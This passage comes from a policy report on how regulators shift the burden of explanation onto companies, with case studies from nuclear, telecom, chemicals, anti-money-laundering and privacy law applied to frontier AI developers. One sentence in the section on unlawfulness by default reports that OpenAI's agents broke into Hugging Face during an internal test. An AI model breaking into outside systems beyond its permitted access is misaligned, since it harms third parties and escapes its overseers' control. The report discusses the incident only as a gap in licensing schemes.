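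By mid-November, ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to do so in time, and the NRC had given another a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until it refuelled on 30 March 2002. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, by the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell (2002), the company relied largely on inspections from 1996, 1998 and 2000 to make its case, but its photographs were too poor to convince the NRC's staff. Meanwhile, the operators of all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had inspected their nozzles or welds and found cracks.

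On 16 November, the director of reactor regulation sent his superior a draft order under section 2.202. He wrote that FirstEnergy had not adequately justified running the reactor past 31 December, and that a potentially hazardous condition existed. The order would have closed Davis-Besse until an inspection showed that the nozzles were free of defects. Nobody had yet seen a cracked nozzle there. At a hearing, the staff would have had the burden of persuasion, but their case was that they lacked "reasonable assurance" of safety. A weak answer from FirstEnergy would have supported that case. Proving that a nozzle was cracked would have been much harder, because it required the inspection FirstEnergy wanted to put off.

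The NRC never issued the order. On 27 November, a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him that the draft had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon, the company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, keep maintenance on backup safety systems to a minimum, and provide extra training and dedicated staff. Almost three months of correspondence and meetings had not produced such an offer, which is good evidence that companies respond when a regulator names a specific measure.

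The next day, 12 to 16 NRC staff members debated the offer for several hours. When the manager in charge asked them to choose between the offer and the order, three chose the order. He then asked whether they thought a nozzle would fail, or some other serious event would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the director accepted the delay. Staff told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles. They did not document their reasons until a year later.

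The draft order had depended on whether FirstEnergy had justified running the reactor, but in the final vote staff had to say whether they expected an accident, so any doubt favoured the company. Staff had chosen the 31 December deadline to give operators time to arrange inspections, and they had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be more dangerous in early January.

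Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around the tube, and NRC staff had expected worse. During repairs, workers found damage that nobody had been looking for. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten away the steel beside one nozzle, leaving a cavity about five inches long, up to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the lid's stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water. FirstEnergy reported the cavity between 6 and 10 March and needed the agency's approval to restart the reactor, according to NRC (2002). In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

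The inspector general found that the NRC seemed to have set itself "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. In his view, a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. He also found that the NRC had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

The commissioners rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied for all five that the order did not require absolute proof. He argued that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later inspection, and that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about cracking. He conceded that the staff should have documented its reasons sooner. The two sides also disputed whether the threat to issue the order had been real. The inspector general reported that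 the director said he never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts. The inspector general's office stood by its report, according to ENR.

Meserve was right that it is unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they knew nothing about, but in defending the delay he considered only the danger they had in mind. An inspection by 31 December would probably have led workers to the cavity several weeks sooner, even though nobody had predicted it. A regulator therefore has reason to insist on missing tests even when it does not expect them to reveal anything alarming.

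Some of the company's answers were also false. In 2006, FirstEnergy admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. NRC (2004) acknowledged its task force's conclusion that better information in autumn 2001 might have led the agency to the leaks and corrosion a few months sooner. The duty to answer on oath did not help the staff detect the deception at the time, though it helped prosecutors punish it years later.

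According to an NRC document list, the agency sent FirstEnergy a demand for information on 14 May 2007. The company had obtained a new analysis of how and when the corrosion developed, and the agency wanted to know why it conflicted with the company's earlier account. That August, FirstEnergy accepted a binding order on how it would handle such information in future.

### China Telecom's written hearing

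The FCC issued a show-cause order to China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, and later revoked its authorisations to provide telephone and other communications services in the United States. In April 2020, several government departments had recommended the revocation because the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. On 24 April, the FCC's staff gave the company 30 days to show cause why the agency should not begin revocation proceedings. They also asked about its ownership, its management and its ties to the Chinese government.

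China Telecom answered in June, after an extension, and denied that it was a security risk. In December, the FCC decided that the answer had not dispelled its concerns and opened the proceedings, which it conducted in writing. In October 2021, it revoked the authorisations and gave the company 60 days to stop providing the services. The FCC relied on the Chinese government's ability to control the company and on evidence that the company had been unreliable in its dealings with American agencies, and did not have to prove that China Telecom had spied on anyone.

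China Telecom appealed, arguing among other things that it should have had a hearing before an administrative judge, with live witnesses. In December 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington held that no statute, regulation, past practice or constitutional rule entitled the company to more than the written procedure. China Telecom had been given several chances to respond and had not shown that live testimony was needed to settle any important question of fact.

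This ruling would help a regulator whose case against a developer relied on documents. It would help less if the case depended on whether a manager had honestly believed that a model needed no tests, since a hearing officer might want to question the manager. National security was also an important factor in the China Telecom case. Even with a written procedure, the FCC took 18 months to go from its first order to revocation, and the company kept its authorisations throughout.

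### The FTC and Meta

The FTC has made much less progress with Meta. Since 2020, the company has been under a privacy order that accompanied a $5 billion penalty. On 3 May 2023, the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why it should not make that order stricter. The agency cited an independent assessor who found gaps in Meta's privacy programme. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented some app developers' access to users' private data.

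The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It also proposed to stop the company from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully with the order. Meta trains frontier models, so the restriction on releases could have covered its AI products, although the FTC proposed it on privacy grounds. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to issue the show-cause order but questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough connected to the original case for the FTC to impose it.

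Meta went to court before it answered. It first asked the federal judge who had approved its settlement to stop the FTC, but he ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction. Two days later, Meta filed a separate suit claiming that the procedure was unconstitutional because the same commissioners bring the accusation and decide the case, Meta would not get a jury, and the law limited the president's power to dismiss commissioners. In March 2024, another federal judge found these claims unlikely to succeed and refused to halt the proceeding. An appeals court also refused, and Meta had to answer that spring, almost a year after the FTC had issued the order.

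Those rulings let the FTC continue but did not resolve Meta's constitutional claims. In 2025, the government stopped defending the limits on dismissing commissioners, which left the agency without its usual lawyers on that point. Two years after the order, the FTC had not decided whether to impose the changes, and it is unclear whether the agency still intends to pursue them.

The proposal's breadth probably contributed to the fight, because a company facing restrictions on all its new products has a strong reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

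### An order for the invented developer

The regulator in the invented example could propose something much narrower. Suppose that a statute lets it issue show-cause orders and leaves it with the burden of persuasion. Its order about the untested model might look like this in outline:

1. An employee has reported that staff have been using a new model for eight weeks, and computing records support the report. The developer's published policy promises tests before any internal use. The regulator has found no test report, but does not know whether the tests took place.
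2. The regulator proposes to ban internal use of the model, except for testing, until the developer has completed the tests in its policy and submitted the results.
3. The developer must explain why the regulator should not impose this ban. It must also say which model staff have been using, how it differs from earlier models, when they began to use it, who approved this, and what tests the team had run by then. If the team ran no tests, the developer must explain why.
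4. A senior executive must sign the answer on oath and attach the test logs and the messages about approval. The developer must preserve all related records.
5. The answer is due in ten days, and the developer may use it to request a hearing.
6. If the developer does not answer, the ban takes effect on the eleventh day.
7. If it does answer, the regulator must give written reasons for accepting or rejecting its account. At a hearing, the regulator must persuade the hearing officer that the developer has produced no credible evidence that the tests came first.

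Under an order like this, if the developer admitted that staff had thought the model too similar to its predecessor to need testing, the ban would still take effect unless the regulator or the hearing officer found that reason convincing.

The ban is also easy to end. If the team spent the eight weeks running the tests, the logs should be enough to prove it, and the regulator can withdraw the order. If the team skipped the tests, the developer can run them now and lose the use of the model until they are finished. Any penalty for the earlier breach would need a separate case. A dispute over whether a lightly retrained model counts as new under the policy would be harder to resolve and might well need the hearing.

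Under item 7, the regulator still has the burden of persuasion, because it loses if the developer produces a dated log and the hearing officer is unsure whether the log is credible. The developer could argue with some merit that item 7 in effect shifts the burden to it, since the regulator only has to prove an absence of evidence.

Ten days is shorter than the periods in the American examples because staff would be using the model in the meantime. A regulator that chose the date merely for convenience could face the same problem as the NRC. The regulator should also expect the developer to make an offer, perhaps to let fewer people use the model or to monitor them more closely. Accepting may be sensible, but the written reasons required by item 7 should explain why the offer makes the missing tests less urgent.

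### AI statutes and bills

No AI statute in force appears to provide for show-cause orders against frontier developers, so the hypothetical regulator would need a new law. California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act rely on the state's attorney general to seek penalties in court. The EU's preliminary findings under the AI Act come closest, but a provider does not lose the case simply by failing to reply to them.

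Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full licensing regime for frontier models in the United States would almost certainly need legislation. But they counted the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools, and the Meta case suggests one way to use them. If the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI or Anthropic ended in a settlement with a binding order, the agency could later issue a show-cause order to change its terms. The FTC could not use this approach with a developer that had never been under an FTC order.

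The *FRONTIER Act*, proposed in Congress by Jay Obernolte (2026), would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they do. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. These provisions would require developers to explain themselves, but they contain no show-cause order.

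The bill puts a heavier burden on the federally licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The organisation could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

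## Rules that presume against a developer until it answers

A show-cause order applies to one company and one measure. Legislators can instead write a rule in advance that decides a matter against any company that fails to prove or explain something. These default-burden rules differ in strength. The mildest is the adverse inference, where a decision-maker treats a party's failure to answer or produce records as evidence against it. A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because its conclusion stands until the company disproves it. Under a prohibition until approval, an activity is illegal until the company persuades an authority to allow it.

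| Rule | What sets it off | What rebuts it | If the rebuttal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The company withholds or has lost evidence that it should have | The evidence itself, or a good reason for its absence | The decision-maker may count the gap against the company, but the regulator can still lose |
| Rebuttable presumption | A fact named in the law | Evidence that the conclusion is wrong in this case | The conclusion stands, although nobody has proved it |
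| Prohibition until approval | The company wants to do something that the law restricts | Proof that it meets the conditions for approval | The activity remains illegal |

English courts were drawing adverse inferences by 1722. In Armory v Delamirie, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and returned the empty socket. When the goldsmith did not produce the jewel at the trial, the judge told the jury to value it as the finest stone that would fit. The boy still had to show that the shop had taken a jewel from him.

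The US Department of Commerce does something similar when it investigates whether a foreign company sells goods in America at unfairly low prices. It depends on the company's own sales records, and if the company does not cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may fill the gaps with facts unfavourable to it. Nippon Steel told the department that it could not supply a figure for converting between two measures of its steel's weight, and found only after the deadline that it could. In 2003, a federal appeals court allowed the department to hold this against the company without showing that it had meant to hide anything. Carelessness was enough if a reasonable company would have kept the records and found them. Under a rule like that, Anthropic's incomplete search of July 2026 would count against it only if a reasonably careful company would have found the missing transcripts.

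Presumptions differ in how much a company must show to rebut them. In American federal civil trials, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production, so some credible evidence is enough to put the matter back in dispute. Other presumptions shift the burden of persuasion. The British Parliament enacted one for senior bank managers, then dropped it before it took effect. Either kind is easiest to defend when the presumed conclusion is nearly always true given the fact that triggers it, and when a company can easily prove that it is an exception.

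A rule that prohibits a product until an authority approves it requires no evidence to take effect. Medicines and passenger aircraft are regulated this way, and some American proposals would treat frontier models similarly. If the authority never replies, the product stays prohibited unless the law provides otherwise.

In the hypothetical case of the untested model, an adverse inference would let a hearing officer treat the missing test report as a sign that nobody ran the tests. A presumption could treat any model in internal use without a filed report as untested, so the regulator would only have to show that staff were using the model and had filed no report. A prohibition would bar staff from using the model, except to test it, until an authority had accepted the results.

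### The presumption about computing power

The clearest presumption in the EU AI Act concerns a model's capabilities. Under Article 51, a model with "high-impact capabilities" is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider takes on the safety duties in Article 55. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The amendments of July 2026 kept this threshold, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

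A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually know before training starts, because they have to plan and reserve the computers. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notice that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules explain how it will judge such arguments. The provider should supply benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's size, design and training too. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, but it will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the model could still answer the dangerous requests that the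 provider plans to block.

The guidelines give the provider the burden of "adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production. But under Article 52(3) the Commission rejects poorly supported arguments when the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model lacks systemic risks, which is closer to a burden of persuasion. If the evidence about a model's capabilities were evenly balanced, the provider would probably lose.

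Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The safety duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, including while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider that never notifies the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway.

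A provider that fails to rebut the presumption has to carry out the safety duties, but it has not broken any rule. A careful developer would perform many of those duties anyway. Because the consequence is mild, the test that triggers the presumption can be fairly crude.

The threshold has become cruder with time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice the threshold. A new model trained with that much compute in 2026 would be far from the most advanced, but its provider would still have to prove that. If there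 are enough such models, the presumption will no longer be wrong only "exceptionally".

The threshold also misses some models. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of weights, also called parameters, that are active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that V3, its model of December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

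6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a third of the threshold, although V3 rivalled leading models of its time on many benchmarks.

The Commission can designate a model like V3 under Article 52(4), but it must justify the designation itself, using the criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment only six months after the designation, and only for reasons that have arisen since then.

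### Complying without the code

Article 55 contains a less obvious rule that puts the burden of showing compliance on the provider by default. A provider can show that it meets the safety duties by following the Commission's code of practice. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 53 has a similar rule for documentation and copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

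The European Commission expects a company in Meta's position to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. If the code called for independent evaluators and the company used only its own staff, it would have to disclose this difference and explain why its staff's tests are just as reliable, perhaps because the staff evaluators report directly to the board and an outside auditor repeats a sample of their work.

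Companies outside the code can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Signatories get lighter supervision, which focuses on whether they keep to the code, and the Commission may reduce their fines. They are not presumed to comply with the Act, because only a harmonised standard provides that presumption.

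The consequences of a poor explanation are unclear. A provider that submits nothing has arguably broken Article 55 by failing to demonstrate anything, and the Commission could seek a fine without proving that the provider's safety measures were bad. If the provider submits a weak gap analysis, the Commission would have to explain why the measures are inadequate, which is much of what it would need to prove a breach. The Commission also only "expects" a gap analysis in its guidelines, and a court could read the Act differently.

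### Unlawfulness by default

*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed a much stronger rule, "unlawfulness by default". A company would assess the risk of its AI system and certify the result. If the risk was high, the system would be illegal until a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, approved it.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, developed this into a licensing scheme. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to show a licensing agency that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public would see the company's justification, or at least a summary, and the agency could require audits and renewals. Malgieri and Pasquale take their definition of "high-risk" from the draft AI Act, which covered AI in products such as cars and medical devices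 and in areas such as hiring, education and policing. The scheme could start with the largest companies, for instance those whose systems affect more than a million people. Elsewhere, however, they require justification for all AI systems before sale. That would be a much larger undertaking, and they do not reconcile the two versions.

The argument begins with the claim that punishment after the fact comes too late. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but point out that the authority would have harmed users whether it acted or not. A licence would avoid this dilemma by stopping a bad system before anyone depends on it. But people also lose out if an agency wrongly refuses a good system, and they are less likely to complain because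 they never had it. The agency would also still need powers to act later because, as the paper concedes, a company can get a licence and then abandon its promises. The argument is strongest for harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The scheme also assumes that a company can justify a system even when nobody can fully explain it. Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for a system's decision, from a justification, which compares the system with a norm and offers proof that it conforms. A bank, for example, could show that its lending model is accurate and does not use ethnicity, without having to trace how the model reached each decision.

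This works only if the standard is precise. The paper proposes that companies prove their systems are not unfair and not manipulative, yet it concedes that European data protection law does not define fairness well. A company cannot prove an open-ended negative, so an agency that wanted to refuse a licence could always find a reason. The problem is worse for frontier models, because the list of high-risk uses is designed for systems with a known use. The provider of a general-purpose model would have to justify it for hiring, policing, education and much else at once. An agency could avoid some of these problems by requiring set tests and specifying acceptable results, but a licence would then prove less than the paper calls for.

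Another premise is that European law already puts the burden on companies. Under Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that handles personal data must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a rebuttable presumption that the organisation's processing is unlawful. A European Court of Justice ruling gives them some support. In December 2023, after hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. But the burden arose because someone had sued. The agency had not needed approval to start holding the data, and the paper itself notes that the GDPR does not require prior authorisation for high-risk processing. Article 5(2) therefore supports a burden of persuasion much better than it supports a ban pending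 approval.

The proposal also needs an agency that can judge the applications. Malgieri and Pasquale complain that underfunded regulators cannot keep up with AI companies, but licensing would require those regulators to examine every high-risk system before it went on sale. The paper suggests charging fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drug applications, and expanding existing institutions until better ones exist. Fees would pay for staff, but an agency would still have to find people who understood the systems and could resist pressure to approve them quickly.

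Even if all these premises held, the scheme would not have covered the events of summer 2026. Malgieri and Pasquale would require a licence before a system goes on sale, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The licence requirement would have to extend to internal use and some kinds of testing to cover such an incident.

### No data, no market

European chemicals law uses a prohibition to make thousands of companies satisfy one agency. Before the REACH regulation took effect in 2007, public authorities had to assess the roughly 100,000 chemicals that had been on the market since before 1981, and they had put only 141 on their priority lists. REACH moved the work to industry. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year without first registering it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).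 The registration file describes the substance's properties, hazards and uses, and larger quantities require more data.

The prohibition is weaker than its heading suggests. ECHA normally has three weeks to check that a file is complete, and Article 20 expressly excludes data quality from this check. If ECHA does not object in time, the company may go ahead. ECHA examines the contents later, and at first the law required it to do so for only 5 per cent of files.

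In 2018, ECHA examined 286 files and found important gaps in 211 (74 per cent). ECHA concentrates on files it suspects, so this is not a fair estimate for all files. Still, so many failures more than a decade after REACH took effect suggest that companies had learned to submit just enough to pass the first check. In 2020, the Commission raised the minimum share of files ECHA must check to 20 per cent. When ECHA finds a gap, it asks for the missing data and often allows years for new studies, while the substance usually stays on the market.

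REACH still produced far more information than the system it replaced. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, and regulators can now at least see which data are missing. A prohibition gets companies to submit files, but the quality of those files depends on how many of them the agency reads and how soon.

REACH has a separate authorisation procedure for the most dangerous chemicals, which places the burden of persuasion on the applicant. In 2016, the Commission authorised a company to keep selling two lead-based pigments for paint, although it was unclear whether safer alternatives existed for some uses. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The court held that the applicant had to prove that no suitable alternatives were available, and that any remaining uncertainty had to count against the applicant. The Court of Justice upheld the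 annulment in 2021.

An AI regulator would have an easier task than ECHA if the rule covered only frontier models, because a few companies release a few dozen such models a year and a modest team could read every file. If the rule covered all high-risk AI systems, let alone all AI systems, the regulator would probably end up checking files for completeness, as ECHA does.

### Unexplained wealth orders

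The United Kingdom has a presumption that people can escape with almost any answer. Since January 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) and a few other bodies have been able to ask the High Court for an unexplained wealth order, which requires someone to explain how they obtained a property. As Parliament originally wrote the test, the court had to be satisfied of these points:

- There is reasonable cause to believe that the person holds the property and that it is worth more than £50,000.
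- There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's known lawful income would not have been enough to obtain it.
- The person is a senior foreign official from outside the European Economic Area, or a relative or close associate of one. Alternatively, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person, or someone connected with them, has taken part in serious crime.

If the person does not respond in time and has no reasonable excuse, the courts presume that the property is "recoverable", which broadly means it came from crime. The state can then use civil proceedings to take the property unless the holder proves otherwise. But the presumption does not apply to anyone who "purports to comply" with the order, so the NCA has to prove its case in the ordinary way even if the answer is evasive. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is a crime punishable by up to two years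 in prison.

The orders can still be useful because the answers contain evidence. Mansoor Hussain, a Leeds businessman whom the NCA suspected of laundering money for criminals, replied to an order in 2019 with a 127-page statement and dozens of files of documents. Investigators used this material to identify more of his property. In 2020, he gave up houses, flats and land worth almost £10 million to settle the case.

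The NCA lost NCA v Baker the same year. It had obtained orders over three London homes worth about £80 million, which the daughter and grandson of Kazakhstan's former president owned through offshore entities. The NCA believed that the money had come from the daughter's late ex-husband, whom it suspected of serious crime. In April 2020, Mrs Justice Lang cancelled the orders. She found that the NCA had made unreliable assumptions about who paid for the homes and had not fairly assessed the information from the owners' lawyers. She also held that a complicated offshore structure was not enough on its own to suggest wrongdoing. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal, and the NCA faced a legal bill of about £1.5 million.

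Parliament amended the law in March 2022. An agency can now get an order if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone obtained the property through unlawful conduct, even if their lawful income could have paid for it. When an offshore company or trust holds the property, the court can require one of its officers to answer. The court can also give the agency up to 186 days, instead of 60, to study a response while the property is frozen. An agency that loses no longer has to pay the other side's costs unless it acted unreasonably, dishonestly or improperly.

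The orders have nevertheless remained rare. The government had predicted about 20 a year, but by the time of the reform the NCA had used them in only four investigations. Published counts of the orders in those four investigations range from nine to 15, apparently because one investigation can produce several. The Serious Fraud Office obtained its first order in January 2025, over a house in the Lake District. The total so far is probably no more than a few dozen.

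The presumption would also be weak against AI developers. A frontier developer has lawyers and would always send some kind of answer, so a presumption that applied only to silence would hardly ever take effect. The NCA's problem of tracing money through several countries would not carry over to AI, because a regulator investigating a frontier developer usually knows which company has the records.

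### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on an inadequate answer from the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot, which had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January, the Garante gave the companies 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, where it came from, what they used it for and on what legal basis. It also asked whether they stored the data in China and what they had used to train their models.

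The companies replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called this reply completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before.

The GDPR lets data protection authorities restrict processing, so the Garante could block DeepSeek's chatbot without a special presumption against the company. The block took effect before the Garante had finished investigating how the chatbot used personal data, which left DeepSeek in much the same position as a company under a default-burden rule.

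DeepSeek's objection to the Garante's jurisdiction was weak, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading the app. A company that really is outside a regulator's jurisdiction should be able to say so without suffering for it, but the companies behind DeepSeek could have raised their objection and still answered the questions. Since they denied that the law applied to them at all, the Garante had little reason to wait out the remaining 18 days.

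The block on DeepSeek did not produce the missing explanation, at least at first, and people in Italy could reportedly still reach the chatbot through its website. OpenAI had responded more fully in 2023, when the Garante restricted ChatGPT before asking for a full account. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, then published more about how it used personal data, let people object to that use and added an age check. ChatGPT returned after about four weeks. OpenAI evidently wanted to keep its Italian users, whereas DeepSeek's owners had told the Garante that they did no business in Italy.

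## How much evidence should trigger a demand

A trigger threshold is the evidence a regulator must have before it may use a power. Italy's Garante needed no evidence of a breach before it questioned DeepSeek, whereas Britain's National Crime Agency has to satisfy a judge before it can make someone explain how they paid for a house. The threshold is hard to set because regulators mostly ask questions when they lack evidence. If it is too high, a regulator has to know the answer before it may ask, but if it is too low, companies may spend a lot of money answering questions that officials ask only out of curiosity.

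### From curiosity to serious doubt

The lowest threshold is no evidence at all. In the 1940s, a federal court ordered Morton Salt and other American salt producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices. They reported to the FTC that they had complied, and the agency accepted their reports. About four years later, with no evidence of a violation, the FTC ordered them to file much more detailed reports, with price lists and terms of sale, to show they were still complying. Morton and one other company refused and called the order a "fishing expedition".

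In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could demand information even if it had no specific evidence of a violation. An agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or because it wants assurance that companies are obeying the law. The Court required that the agency have authority over the subject, that its demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. When one company warned that the FTC might next make car manufacturers file automobiles with their reports, the Court replied that these limits would stop the agency well short of that. It added that companies should ask an agency to narrow a demand before they complain to a court.

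Both companies were already under a court order, so the FTC had more reason to check on them than on a company with a clean record. But the Court's reasoning did not depend on this, and American courts have since applied the same three limits to agency subpoenas generally.

A regulator needs some evidence of a problem before it makes a company create new information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order manufacturers to test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" to health. In 1986 it ordered three sets of animal tests on 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an industrial ingredient that about 400 workers handled. Earlier studies suggested that the acid harmed the livers and fetuses of laboratory animals. The manufacturers replied that their workers wore gloves, and that the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk was more likely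 than not.

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA in an opinion by Chief Judge Patricia Wald. To require safety tests on an acid, the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting a risk. The probability could be well below 50 per cent, but a hunch was not enough. The EPA could infer from how workers handled the acid that it sometimes reached their skin. It had to rebut the manufacturers' evidence about gloves only if that evidence made skin contact no more than a theoretical possibility.

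Wald relied partly on the structure of the statute, which sets a higher test for restricting a chemical than for ordering tests on it. If the EPA could already prove the risk, it would have no need for the tests. She also quoted another appeals court, which had said that the EPA could not order tests out of "little more than scientific curiosity". The Supreme Court had let the FTC act on "official curiosity" in the salt case. The difference makes sense, because it costs much less to copy a price list than to dose animals for 90 days. (Since 2016, the EPA has also been able to order some tests without finding a risk, if it needs the data to assess a chemical.)

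By the same logic, an AI regulator should be able to ask a developer for existing test logs without any suspicion, but should have some basis for concern before making the developer run an expensive new test.

The EU AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. A general worry about AI is therefore not enough, but the Act does not say how strong the panel's reasons must be.

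This threshold restrains the panel more than the European Commission, which can send a request for information without any alert. An alert matters more if the Commission wants to examine a model for systemic risks, because Article 92 names alerts as a typical reason to do so. The Commission is also free to ignore an alert. Separately, businesses that build their own products on a model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) that the model's provider has broken the Act, as the overview on Mondaq explains. A well-supported complaint can give the office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

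Under EU competition law, the Commission must have "sufficiently serious indications" of an infringement before it orders a surprise inspection of a company. In February 2017 it inspected the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché. The EU's General Court ruled in 2020 that the Commission had sufficient grounds to suspect them of sharing details of suppliers' discounts, but not of sharing their future commercial strategies, and it annulled the part of the inspection orders that covered those strategies. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the rest, because most of the Commission's evidence came from interviews with suppliers that its officials had not properly recorded. A regulator that has to meet such a threshold must be able to show later what it knew when it acted.

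American energy regulators use a "serious doubt" test when they decide which costs an electricity company may pass on to its customers. The company has to prove that a rate increase is reasonable, but it doesn't have to start by defending every expense. In a 1980 decision about Minnesota Power & Light, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission explained that if another party creates serious doubt about an expense, the company must dispel the doubt and prove that the expense was prudent. The other party is often a large customer, a state's consumer advocate or the regulator's own staff.

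Some state regulators apply the same test. In 2013, Missouri's Supreme Court refused to presume that a gas utility had spent prudently when it bought gas from its own affiliate, because a utility may have reason to overpay a sister company. An AI regulator could similarly presume that tests by an independent evaluator were sound, but not tests by the team trying to release the model.

It is debatable whether "serious doubt" requires more evidence than "sufficiently serious indications", because the two tests come from different legal systems. Serious doubt has the heavier legal effect because it leaves the company with the burden of persuasion. An inspection is more intrusive, but the Commission must still prove its case afterwards.

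### A higher test for suspending drug distributors

In 2016 the US Congress raised a threshold of this kind. Doctors, pharmacies, distributors and manufacturers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle opioids and other controlled drugs. To revoke a registration, the DEA normally issues a show-cause order, and the doctor or company can keep handling the drugs until the agency makes a final decision. But if the DEA finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", it can suspend the registration immediately, without notice or a hearing.

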